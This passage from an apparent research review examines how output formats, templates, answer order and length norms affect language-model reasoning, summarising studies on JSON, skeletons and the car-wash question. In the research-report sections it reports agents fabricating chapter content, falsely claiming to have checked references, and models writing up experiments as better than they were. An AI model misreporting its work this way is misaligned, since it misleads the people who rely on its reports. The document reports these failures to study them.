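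One example is the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one junction to another. This problem is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory, and complexity theorists widely believe that NL is larger than TC⁰. If so, no fixed-depth transformer that must immediately answer "yes" or "no" can be right on every map. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that this limit disappears if the grammar allows intermediate steps before the answer, because the transformer can then use the text it writes as memory and still finish in the required form.

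The theorem is about worst cases on inputs of unlimited size, so a model may still do well on a small map. It also covers only finite sets of outputs. That excludes JSON objects with a free-text reasoning field of unlimited length, so the theorem can't explain the losses that Lee and colleagues measured. It applies to templates that ask for only a verdict from a model with no reasoning trace.

Their experiments fit this account better than the idea that masking causes the loss. The models solved word problems in which letters replaced the numbers, and answered with a formula. When the models answered without showing any working, enforcing the grammar made little difference. Across nine models, it lowered the score once, by one point, and raised it by up to five. Without enforcement, reasoning in prose before answering raised scores by as much as nine points. The CRANE method lets the model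 write freely and enforces the grammar only between an opening and a closing delimiter that the model produces. It scored between two and ten points above unenforced reasoning, partly because it prevented syntax errors.

Fan found a practical example of the same problem. On hard maths, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in prose and 17.0% when the prompt asked for a JSON object containing only the answer. Adding a "reasoning" field raised the score to 58.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.7% with the same answer-only prompt. No software enforced the format, so Haiku may have written its working outside the object. Either way, asking for a bare answer doesn't suppress reasoning in every model.

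### Shorter answers

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the schema did leave room for reasoning, so something else must have caused the losses. They suggest that asking for formatted output made the models write out less reasoning. In about 110,000 pairs of formatted and prose answers to the same question, the formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

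They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly in prose and counted how often its formatted answer was wrong. Overall, about a quarter of the formatted answers were wrong. The share was lowest when the two answers were about the same length and rose above 40% when the formatted answer was much shorter. The pattern was nearly the same with and without enforcement, which is more evidence that the decoder isn't the cause.

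This suggests that the missing tokens did the harm, but doesn't prove it. The rate also rose above 40% when the formatted answer was much longer. Difficulty may again explain both results, since length could just differ most on the questions that the model was least sure of. The quarter also overstates the effect of the format, because the models sampled each answer only once, at a temperature of 1, and two prose answers to the same question would sometimes disagree too. Shortening can't be the only cause. In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 752 tokens in prose and 852 in JSON, yet its accuracy fell from 60% to 34%. Telling the model to write less, without changing the format, would test the effect of length more directly.

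### Reasoning first, formatting second

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, doing them one after the other should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by generating answers in two passes, with no mention of a format in the first. Compared with formatting in a single pass, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. In maths, every open model scored five to ten points lower with single-pass formatting than in prose. With two passes, each scored within one point of its prose score or slightly above it.

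A second pass can raise accuracy above that of the original prose, which complicates the interpretation. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B scored about seven points higher after reformatting than in the original prose. Copying an answer into JSON can't make it more correct, but the second call also contained the question, so the model had a chance to finish or correct its work. A tidier answer may also have been easier to score. A fair control would give the prose condition a second call too. Nguyen and colleagues have a similar problem, because their second pass used Qwen3-32B to extract answers from the reasoning of smaller models.

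The other approach turned on the models' thinking mode, so they wrote a reasoning trace before the formatted answer. The prompt still included the format instructions, but these seem to have had little effect on the thinking. Sentences about formatting made up at most 3% of the trace, and each question received a similar number of thinking tokens with and without a format (a correlation of 0.72).

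Thinking can raise accuracy with or without a format, so the format's effect is best measured by comparing formatted and prose answers that both follow a reasoning trace. In that comparison, no open model lost more than about three points on average on any of the three reasoning tasks. However, thinking sometimes lowered the prose score too, and a small loss is less reassuring when the prose score it is measured against has dropped. Olmo 3 7B's prose score on ZebraLogic fell from 69.3% to 51.7%, possibly because long traces ran into the limit of 8,192 tokens. Still, these results are good evidence that a requested template does much less harm to reasoning when the model can reason in a trace before answering.

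Fan put both stages into a single reply by telling the model to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku 4.5's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in prose, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than it did in prose. Some of the recovery may come from a simpler schema, because the new prompt also asked for a much simpler JSON object than the one it replaced.

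### Writing quality

On WritingBench, asking for LaTeX lowered the scores that an AI judge, GPT-5.2, gave to the writing. To test whether the judge was reacting to the markup, Lee and colleagues also had it score the prose with the markup removed. Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points with the markup and 7.8 without it, while GPT-5 nano lost 4.8 and 4.0. The request had evidently changed the writing itself, and the researchers conclude that it made the writing worse.

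For Qwen3 8B, however, stripping the markup reduced the loss from 13.7 points to 10.1, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the markup's effect on the judge's scores. Stripping the markup also doesn't remove every effect of a format. If a request for LaTeX makes a model write a shorter piece or divide it into more sections, the stripped text will keep those features, and the judge may lower the score for them regardless of the quality of the content.

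Thinking didn't eliminate the loss on writing tasks. It raised GPT-5 nano's score for plain prose from 61.7% to 71.1% but raised its LaTeX score by less, so the loss grew from 4.8 points to 7.9. A likely reason is that a model can solve a maths problem in its trace and then copy the answer, but it still has to compose an essay in the visible reply while formatting it. Two-pass generation, which lets the model compose the essay before formatting it, reduced the loss to 1.5 points without thinking and 1.1 with it.

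### When structure helped

Lee and colleagues examined the gains in these experiments by hand and found several causes, some of which had little to do with reasoning. SmolLM3 3B scored 22.9% on GPQA in prose, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a format that made it pick a valid option could only help. Olmo 3.1 32B gave up on 16% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in prose and guessed. A required reasoning field stopped the guessing, and most of Olmo's gains disappeared once the researchers excluded the guesses.

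Other gains look real. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on ZebraLogic by roughly 4 to 13 points in most formats. For each model, the researchers examined 100 puzzles that it had solved only with a format, and found that its failures in prose were mostly genuine mistakes in working through the clues. A separate field for reasoning seems to have made the models more methodical. Neither model showed a similar benefit in science or maths.

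The Nemotron 3 Nano result is the most relevant to habits learned in post-training. When the prompt didn't request a format, the model tended to start its answer to a ZebraLogic puzzle with a Markdown table and fill in the cells before working through the clues. Early mistakes in the table then spread to the rest of the answer. When the prompt requested JSON, the model wrote a reasoning field instead of the table, and accuracy rose by 8.4 points. The "freeform" baseline therefore had a format too, and it did more harm than the requested one. Any accuracy loss measured against freeform answers is the difference in accuracy between a requested format and the model's habitual one. If the habitual format is bad for the task, the experiment will understate the loss from formatting or even show a gain.

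### A prose prompt with the same content

A long JSON schema imposes a syntax and also requires extra content, such as a list of known values or a check of the result, which could distract a model in any format. Fan therefore wrote a prose prompt that required the same content under labelled sections. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long, the matched prose prompt 1,280, and the ordinary prose prompt, which was only an instruction to think step by step, 82. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, averaged over three runs.

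| Model | Ordinary prose | Matched prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The extra content alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by nearly 9. Switching from matched prose to JSON lowered them by a further 28 and 19 points. Sonnet's score did not drop measurably.

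Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Of its 100 JSON answers, 49 hit the limit, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose to 81.7%. At 8,192 tokens it reached 84.0%, still 4.7 points below ordinary prose, with 2% of answers cut off. The remaining gap may reflect the extra content rather than the JSON, because the matched prose prompt scored only 80.7% at the lower limit. Fan would have to run the matched prose prompt at 8,192 tokens to find out.

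Token limits can also distort a comparison in favour of JSON. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in prose on GSM8K, where it normally scores about 92%. He had left thinking mode on, and the reasoning traces used up the token limit before the model reached an answer. He noticed the problem because the score was absurdly low, but a smaller distortion would have been easy to miss.

GPT-4o-mini's results are the better evidence that a demanding schema can harm reasoning. None of its JSON answers hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan's explanation is "capacity competition", meaning that keeping track of brackets, fields and types uses some of the ability that the model needs for the maths. On this account, only models with ability to spare can follow the schema without getting worse at the maths.

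That account fits the results, but capacity is hard to measure independently. Haiku and Sonnet are almost equally accurate in prose, so by that measure they should have coped equally well. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used 94, which suggests that Sonnet had more spare capacity. This difference explains why Haiku ran out of tokens, but it is weaker evidence that Haiku ran short of anything else.

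Sonnet's result is also less secure than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier batch, while its scores in prose and with simpler schemas hardly changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was serving the model. Even if that is right, a user that week would have lost about 30 points by using the long schema with a model that had seemed unaffected by format.

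The worst result came from forced function calling, in which the model must reply by filling in the arguments of a function. GPT-4o-mini scored 10%, compared with 60% in prose and 51% in the API's ordinary JSON mode. It tended to send only the arguments, with no working before them. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it usually didn't, and it scored 57%. The lack of room for working before the answer, which is the situation the *CRANE* proof describes, lowered the score more than the format of the arguments did.

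Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, on 133 problems from the AIME, a maths competition. It solved 128 in prose and 121 in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a difference that isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.09$). With extended thinking on, it solved 126 in JSON. A similar small drop on GPQA wasn't significant either. These results give some reason to doubt that stronger models are immune, but the differences are too small to establish that JSON lowers their accuracy.

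*Mind the Gap* (2026) found smaller effects in a matched comparison on a very different task, image editing. Four models made better decisions in free text than in JSON, by about four percentage points on average. The gap was 8.7 points for GPT-4o and one point for Claude. Markdown scored about the same as free text.

### The disagreement over Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues report that JSON does not hurt Claude Haiku 4.5's performance, while Fan reports a loss of 36 points. Both used problems from the MATH benchmark, but their set-ups were otherwise quite different.

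| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Two fields, reasoning and answer | 25 kinds of field, seven of them repeated for every step |
| Problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 from the hardest level |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy in prose | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Effect of requesting JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Fan's own results largely settle this. On the hard problems, Haiku scored 90.3% using a schema with only reasoning and answer fields, compared with 86.0% in prose in the same batch, so difficulty alone doesn't cause the loss. With the long schema, raising the token limit to the one Lee and colleagues used recovered most of the loss. The two studies agree where their conditions overlap, and the 36-point loss was measured with a long schema and too low a token limit.

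It is still unclear whether the long schema does any harm once Haiku has enough tokens. An experiment to decide this would test two schemas and the matched prose prompt at two token limits, using the same hard problems each time. If the token limit explains the whole loss, JSON and matched prose should score the same when no answer is cut off. If formatting competes with reasoning, JSON should still score lower, and the gap should widen on harder problems. Given what happened to Sonnet, all the runs would have to take place together. Detecting a gap of four or five points would also take several hundred problems rather than 100.

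### Tests on models of late 2026

The losses measured here are from models released between 2024 and the first half of 2026. Most of the large losses occurred in small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. These results may not apply to the strongest models now in use.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to decide whether to act on a request, ask a question first or propose relaxing a constraint. For instance, if a group choosing a flat has left one preference open, but the same flat is best either way, the model should choose it without asking. When the researchers added explicit JSON requirements to the prompt, the share of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 94.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 85.7% to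 90.6% for Sonnet and from 92.1% to 95.8% for Gemini. Asking for supporting evidence as well raised all three scores further.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the explicit requirements also told the models which decisions were available and what each had to contain, and some of the original prompts already asked for structured output. GPT-6 Astra produced valid JSON under every condition, so better syntax can't explain its improvement. More likely, naming the required parts of an answer prompted the models to consider them, as the "Risks" heading did in the library example. Still, the results show that explicit JSON requirements don't necessarily make these models' decisions less accurate, at least on this task.

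In a follow-up test by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences, the markers that set off a block of code, in 501 of 540 first replies. The scoring program accepted only bare JSON, so it rejected all 501, whatever decision they contained.

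## Bullets, report skeletons and the order of conclusion and reasons

Naming the parts of an answer can lead a model to consider something it would otherwise have skipped, as explicit JSON requirements seem to have done for GPT-6 Astra. But a model can also put something under every heading without analyzing anything. A question whose answer depends on a single consideration helps tell these cases apart.

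One such question spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car must be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In one example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the chatbot called the question trickier than it sounds, recommended walking and then gave three numbered reasons, although the user hadn't asked for a list.

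### Jo's four-part skeleton

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested whether a skeleton could fix the mistake. The skeleton was STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), which job applicants use to organise their stories. Jo's prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to go through the four parts and to say under "Task" what needed to be accomplished. Other prompts gave the model the role of an expert adviser, or facts about the user and the car. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the skeleton on Sonnet 4.6. Both studies set the distance at 100 metres.

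| Model | Prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Question only | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR, facts and further context | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Production prompt with STAR, first profile | 0 of 20 |
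| Sonnet 4.6 | Production prompt with STAR, second profile | 6 of 20 |

The extra facts included that the car was parked in the driveway and its owner was at home, but the model recommended driving in only six trials. With the skeleton and no extra facts, it recommended driving in 17.

Jo credits the Task line, which was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in all three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, everything it writes afterwards can draw on that, so the skeleton works as the written memory described at the start. The match between the Task line and the answer is the study's best evidence that the model did some analysis instead of just filling in a form. But the model may have detected the problem before it wrote the Task line, which would explain both the line and the answer. Writing the Task line for the model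 in each version and letting it continue would test this.

The experiment also had no condition that asked for reasoning in ordinary prose before the answer, so we can't tell whether the four headings mattered or whether any written reasoning would have worked as well. Extra time alone wasn't enough. The adviser role raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, almost as long as with the skeleton, but every answer was still wrong.

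When the model answered wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. The model then corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases without the skeleton and in 2 of 4 with it. Jo suggests that a wrong answer is harder to undo when it is laid out as a full argument. This is plausible, but four wrong answers are too few to establish it.

This study also had a serious scoring error at first. Jo's first program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any response containing both as ambiguous, so every condition scored 0%.

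### The skeleton inside a production prompt

The follow-up began with a fault in Jo's own product, an interview-coaching program called InterviewMate. Its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines and still contained the STAR instructions, but Sonnet 4.6 now recommended walking in most trials. Jo argues that the surrounding instructions made the model state a conclusion before it reasoned.

The main illustration is a reply from a separate manual test, with the car wash 50 metres away. It began "Short answer: Walk." The model then filled in the four parts, and under "Action" it suggested walking there first to check and then driving the car over. It then pointed out that the car had to be driven there, and it ended with "Drive your car to the wash." Because the reply ended by contradicting its opening answer, it doesn't fit Jo's description of the reasoning as a rationalisation of a conclusion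 the model had already reached. A rationalisation would have defended walking. The model was still able to reverse its opening answer, but someone reading the reply as it appeared on screen might have set off on foot before reaching the correction.

In the scored trials, however, none of the 20 responses with the first user profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had reasoned soundly and only stated its conclusion first, some responses should have included this point. With the second profile, seven responses mentioned it, but only two of those counted as correct. The other four correct answers recommended driving without saying that the car had to be there. So in most trials the skeleton seems not to have prompted the analysis at all.

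The study can't show why. Its abstract mentions an instruction to put the "point first", but the printed prompt has no such line. The closest is "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which is about concrete detail and doesn't obviously require the conclusion first. The prompt also required the model to answer as a job candidate, follow several rules about exact figures, and use 30 to 60 words for most answers. Four parts and a recommendation are hard to fit in that length, so the word limit alone could have lowered the scores. The profile mattered too, because the two production conditions used the same instructions but scored 0% and 30%.

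Sonnet 4.6 was also not tested on the bare question. The newer model might have answered correctly without any skeleton, so its perfect score doesn't measure what the skeleton contributed. Both studies used one question and one family of models, with 20 trials in most conditions. The follow-up was run with extended thinking off.

### Right answers without the reasoning

A model can recommend driving because it has noticed that the car must be there, or because driving is its cautious default. To separate these, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions. Each pair differs in one fact, which decides whether a hidden constraint applies. Changing a couch to a lamp, for instance, removes the need for a vehicle. If $p_A$ is how often the model picks the option that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it picks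 that option when the constraint doesn't, the score is

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always chooses to drive gets a score of zero. The ten models scored between 0.41 and 0.88. Human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to select which pairs to keep.

Sonnet 4.5, which got the bare car-wash question wrong in all 20 of Jo's trials, respected the constraint in 94% of cases where it applied, but also in 23% of cases where it didn't apply. The car wash is evidently a hard example even among questions of this kind, so a gain of 85 percentage points on it is weak evidence of the gain to expect on other questions.

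Li, Zhang and colleagues then tried three added instructions on four models. One asked for step-by-step thinking. The other two resemble Jo's Task line: one asked the model to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and the other to break the goal into the steps and resources it needs. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's score when it was asked to break down the goal. Listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's score by about as much, because the model more often applied a constraint that wasn't there. A model asked for necessary conditions will produce some whether or not they matter.

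On an earlier and looser benchmark by the same team, the instruction to list conditions lowered Llama 4 Scout's score from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions it was meant to help with. The overall score still rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because the model did better on questions where the constraint had been removed.

These results are weaker evidence against skeletons than they seem, because the models had to put their choice on the first line. A model with no reasoning trace therefore had to choose before it could list anything. DeepSeek R1 writes a trace first, which may explain why it benefited, but gpt-oss-120b also reasons before answering, and its score fell slightly under the same instruction.

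### Answer first, reasons second

A template that opens with the recommendation prevents the model from writing out its reasoning first, as does a JSON schema that starts with the answer field. Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured which answers models favour under that constraint. They gave seven open models the car-wash question, added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Six models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. As the distance grew, their preference for walking weakened along nearly the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and the six models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking,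 even to a coffee shop ten metres away.

When Xie (2024) wrote *Order Matters in Hallucination*, chatbots commonly said that 9.11 was greater than 9.9 and then justified the answer. Starting from this mistake, Xie gave four models multiple-choice questions from four datasets. One prompt asked for the answer in the first sentence and the logic afterwards, and another asked for the reverse.

Giving the answer first lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 82.1% to 76.4%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 76.9% to 71.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.0% to 83.8%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, three of the four models did better when they answered first. Llama's score, for example, rose from 65.6% to 69.0%.

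Claude's answers to two questions suggest why. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude said no when it had to answer first, then explained away Wole Soyinka's prize as his own and not the country's. When it reasoned first, it answered correctly. Asked when to watch out for vampires, it immediately said that they don't exist when it answered first, but digressed into vampire lore when it reasoned first. Xie concludes that answering first suits common knowledge and reasoning first suits problems with several steps.

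Accuracy understates how much the order mattered. Depending on the model and dataset, the two prompts produced the same answer on only 66% to 90% of questions. The 66% was Gemini's result on a set of logic questions, even though its accuracy there differed by less than two points between the orders. Some of the disagreement may be random. The models date from 2024 and had no separate reasoning trace, so the results don't apply to a current model that has worked through the problem before it writes "Recommendation".

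### Training a model to use a template

The skeletons discussed so far came from the prompt. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared requesting a template in the prompt with training the model on it. The task was function calling, in which the model had to choose a function and fill in its arguments. The template has seven steps: identify the functions, decide whether any is relevant, read its documentation, extract the arguments from the user's request, convert them where necessary, draft the call and check it.

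The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and similar models to write reasoning in this form for about 10,800 examples. They kept an example only if a model could produce an acceptable call from the reasoning. They then fine-tuned four open models on these examples, on free-form reasoning, or on the calls alone. The table gives average scores on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark.

| Model | Untrained, no reasoning | Untrained, template requested | Trained on calls alone | Trained on free-form reasoning | Trained on template |
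|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.6 | 46.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58.9 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77.3 | 73.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

Mistral 7B scored nearly 11 points lower when prompted to use the template, but after training it scored highest with that same template. Qwen's results reversed in the same way, but by less. A format that lowers a model's scores when requested in a prompt can therefore raise them once the model has learned the format, at least when it learned from examples in which the reasoning worked. However, most of the improvement came simply from training on function calls. The template's advantage over free-form reasoning was between 0.4 and 2.2 points.

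Training did not help on every benchmark. On Nexus, Qwen scored 40.8% when the prompt requested the template and 37.1% after training on it. Dang and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortage of examples in which one function call contains another.

Their comparison of templates shows more about when a model merely fills in a skeleton. Training on the detailed template gave Llama and Mistral 7B higher overall scores than training on a simpler one. But on questions that test whether any of the functions is relevant, the simpler template did better, by 80.3% to 75.6% for Llama and 74.1% to 70.1% for Mistral. A template that devotes most of its steps to composing a function call may encourage the model to make one when it shouldn't. This is a guess, but it would match GPT-5.4's tendency to find constraints when asked to list them.

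The template in this study guides the work before the call, not the layout of a finished answer, so the gains don't show that fixed headings in a report would improve the analysis.

### Bullets against prose

Few experiments have tested bullets by themselves. The Markdown condition in Lee and colleagues' experiments required a reasoning section and an answer section, so it tested labelled sections more than bullets. Jo changed the content of the instructions, and Xie changed the order of answer and reasons. None of the three compared bullets with paragraphs while keeping everything else the same.

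A list makes it easy to leave out how one fact bears on another, as in the library example, so the format may make some difference. But a bullet can contain "because", and a good list of steps may be easier for a model to follow than a rambling paragraph.

The paired method used for the car wash could test this. Researchers could ask a model for the library's boiler decision in bullets and in prose, with the same length limit and the recommendation last in both. They would then change the remaining lease from three years to eight and count how often the recommendation switched to a new boiler in each format. If bullets weaken the reasoning, the bulleted recommendation should switch less often.

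### Research reports

Deep-research agents search the web over many steps and write a long report, usually with headings. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored such reports separately on analytical depth and on readability, which includes clear structure. The study used 100 research tasks and sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types.

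Poor organisation accounted for only 2.3% of the failures, against 11.1% for a lack of analytical depth and 19.0% for fabricated content. An AI judge also rated each report relative to a reference report written by Google's Gemini agent, on a scale where 50 means equally good overall. In 12 of 13 set-ups, all except the Gemini agent itself, the score for depth was lower than the score for readability. MiroThinker, for example, scored 26.0 for depth and 40.4 for readability. Assuming the judge could distinguish form from analysis, the other agents came closer to the reference in form than in analysis.

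In some cases, the report has the expected structure but little content. One task asked MiroThinker to assess power technologies using PESTEL, a checklist of political, economic and other outside influences. The report used the term in a title but contained no PESTEL analysis. It also presented formulas and a simulation method but omitted the probability distributions used in the simulation and the uncertainty of its results.

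In another case, Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters for a review of research on corrosion inhibitors. After finding that it couldn't reach the databases the plan depended on, it kept the plan and filled every chapter with material it had generated itself. The skeleton made this worse, because a report with two empty chapters would have shown the reader what was missing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the agent's behavior to pattern matching and template filling, but they didn't test that explanation.

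Some of this came from the tasks. The power-technology task required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches the web can't conduct. Such a requirement tests whether an agent will admit that it can't honestly complete a section, and these agents often didn't.

Structure also helped to expose gaps. An agent claimed to cover more than 25 tablet devices, but a reader could count only 14 in its specification tables. Another agent was supposed to put its findings about computer chips into one table with six columns, including the reason for each choice and the paper supporting it, but it spread them over several sections, so no chip design had all six details in one place. A missing reason would have shown up as an empty cell in the table, but it is harder to spot under a heading such as "Analysis".

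AI models did much of the classification, so the failure counts are somewhat uncertain. In one analysis, an AI model classified an agent's mention of "Obsidian Bases", an official plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, as a fabrication, but Obsidian released a plugin of that name in 2025. AI judges with out-of-date knowledge can make this mistake about recent facts, so the 19.0% may be too high. However, human experts who checked reports from two of the agents mostly agreed with the AI's classifications.

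The study has no freeform baseline either. Experts created its tasks by adding required lengths, sections and formats to the much shorter questions in an older benchmark. Overall scores stayed about the same on the new tasks, while most agents' citations got worse. But the experts also made the tasks harder, so we can't tell from this comparison how the required structure affected the reports.

### What finished reports leave out

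A finished report can also give a false picture of the work behind it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that had to survey original research on AI-assisted psychotherapy and exclude review articles. It listed 24 references and claimed it had cross-checked them all and that they met the requirements. Several of the links didn't work or pointed to entries that don't exist, and some of the real papers were reviews or commentaries. A reader could discover this only by checking the references, because the report looked just like one from an agent that had checked them.

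*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether two models could invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Readers could discover this only by comparing the write-ups with the experiments. The models may have been following the usual form of a research paper, which presents a contribution, but they might equally have misjudged their own results. Comparing write-ups of the same experiments with and without the standard headings would help to distinguish these explanations.

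## Length norms: fewer words or less thought

A long answer, like a set of headings, can make it look as if the model did more work than it did. Asking for a short answer might remove padding, but it might also remove reasoning. To tell which, we need to separate the length of the visible answer, the length of the hidden reasoning trace, and the number of distinct points the answer makes. Each later row in this invented example, based on the library's boiler, changes only one of these quantities from the first row.

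| Change | Answer the user reads | Words in answer | Words in trace | Points made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Repair it. It is £2,000 cheaper over the three-year lease. | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Longer answer | After weighing both options, the library would be best advised to repair the boiler, because over the three years left on its lease a repair works out £2,000 cheaper. | 29 | 40 | 2 |
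| Longer trace | Repair it. It is £2,000 cheaper over the three-year lease. | 10 | 400 | 2 |
| More points | Repair it: £2,000 cheaper over the lease. Reconsider if renewing. | 10 | 40 | 3 |

The user can't tell the first row from the third, although the model might have checked its sums several times in one and not at all in the other. If the model has a reasoning trace, a word limit may cut only the explanation, but without a trace the limit can also cut the calculation.

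### How preference training lengthens answers

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores, $R$, to people's preferences with the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

If the longer answer wins more often in the training data, a reward model can easily fit that data by giving longer answers higher scores. As with lists, reinforcement learning can then pass this preference on to the language model.

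In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human ratings), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as ratings) and RLCD (AI-generated dialogue, with automatic labels). Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

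The researchers then sorted the answers into bands of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward occurred within bands, and the rest came from answers moving into longer bands. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|.$$

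The reward is highest when the answer is exactly $L$ tokens long, with $L$ set above the model's usual length. Training on this length-only reward reproduced almost all of the gain measured with learned reward models. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those from before reinforcement learning in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the learned reward models.

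A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain the length-trained model's wins. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The length-trained model won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a penalty, standard in this training, for drifting too far from the original model. The original model would be unlikely to produce repetitive padding, so the penalty may have pushed the new model to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate dropped to 53%. Some of the extra words may have added points, as the table above uses the term, though nobody counted the points.

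The reward models also exaggerated the preference for longer answers in their data. Raters chose the longer answer in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. The models learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs they learned easily, raters had preferred the longer answer.

On Stack, the problem went away when the data was balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Preference training therefore doesn't have to lengthen answers, but balancing the data doesn't reliably prevent this.

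Later work tried to correct the scores themselves. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treated each score as the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. It estimated the bonus from how scores rise with length across many answers, then subtracted it. For 33 reward models, this raised accuracy at picking the better of two answers by an average of 3.11 percentage points, ranging from a loss of one point to a gain of nine. The method assumes that real quality doesn't vary with length on average, so where longer answers really are better, it also subtracts points they earned for quality.

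### Concise answers and perceived expertise

Developers can also control length by asking for it in the prompt. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied what else this changes. From 127 papers on conversational agents, the researchers chose 12 style words that often appear in prompts, including "concise", "expert", "helpful" and "friendly". They had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B respond to the opening messages of conversations about practical tasks or daily life. Some prompts requested a style, such as being concise, while a neutral prompt requested none. Qwen3-8B also served as a judge, comparing the styled and neutral answers on each of the 12 traits.

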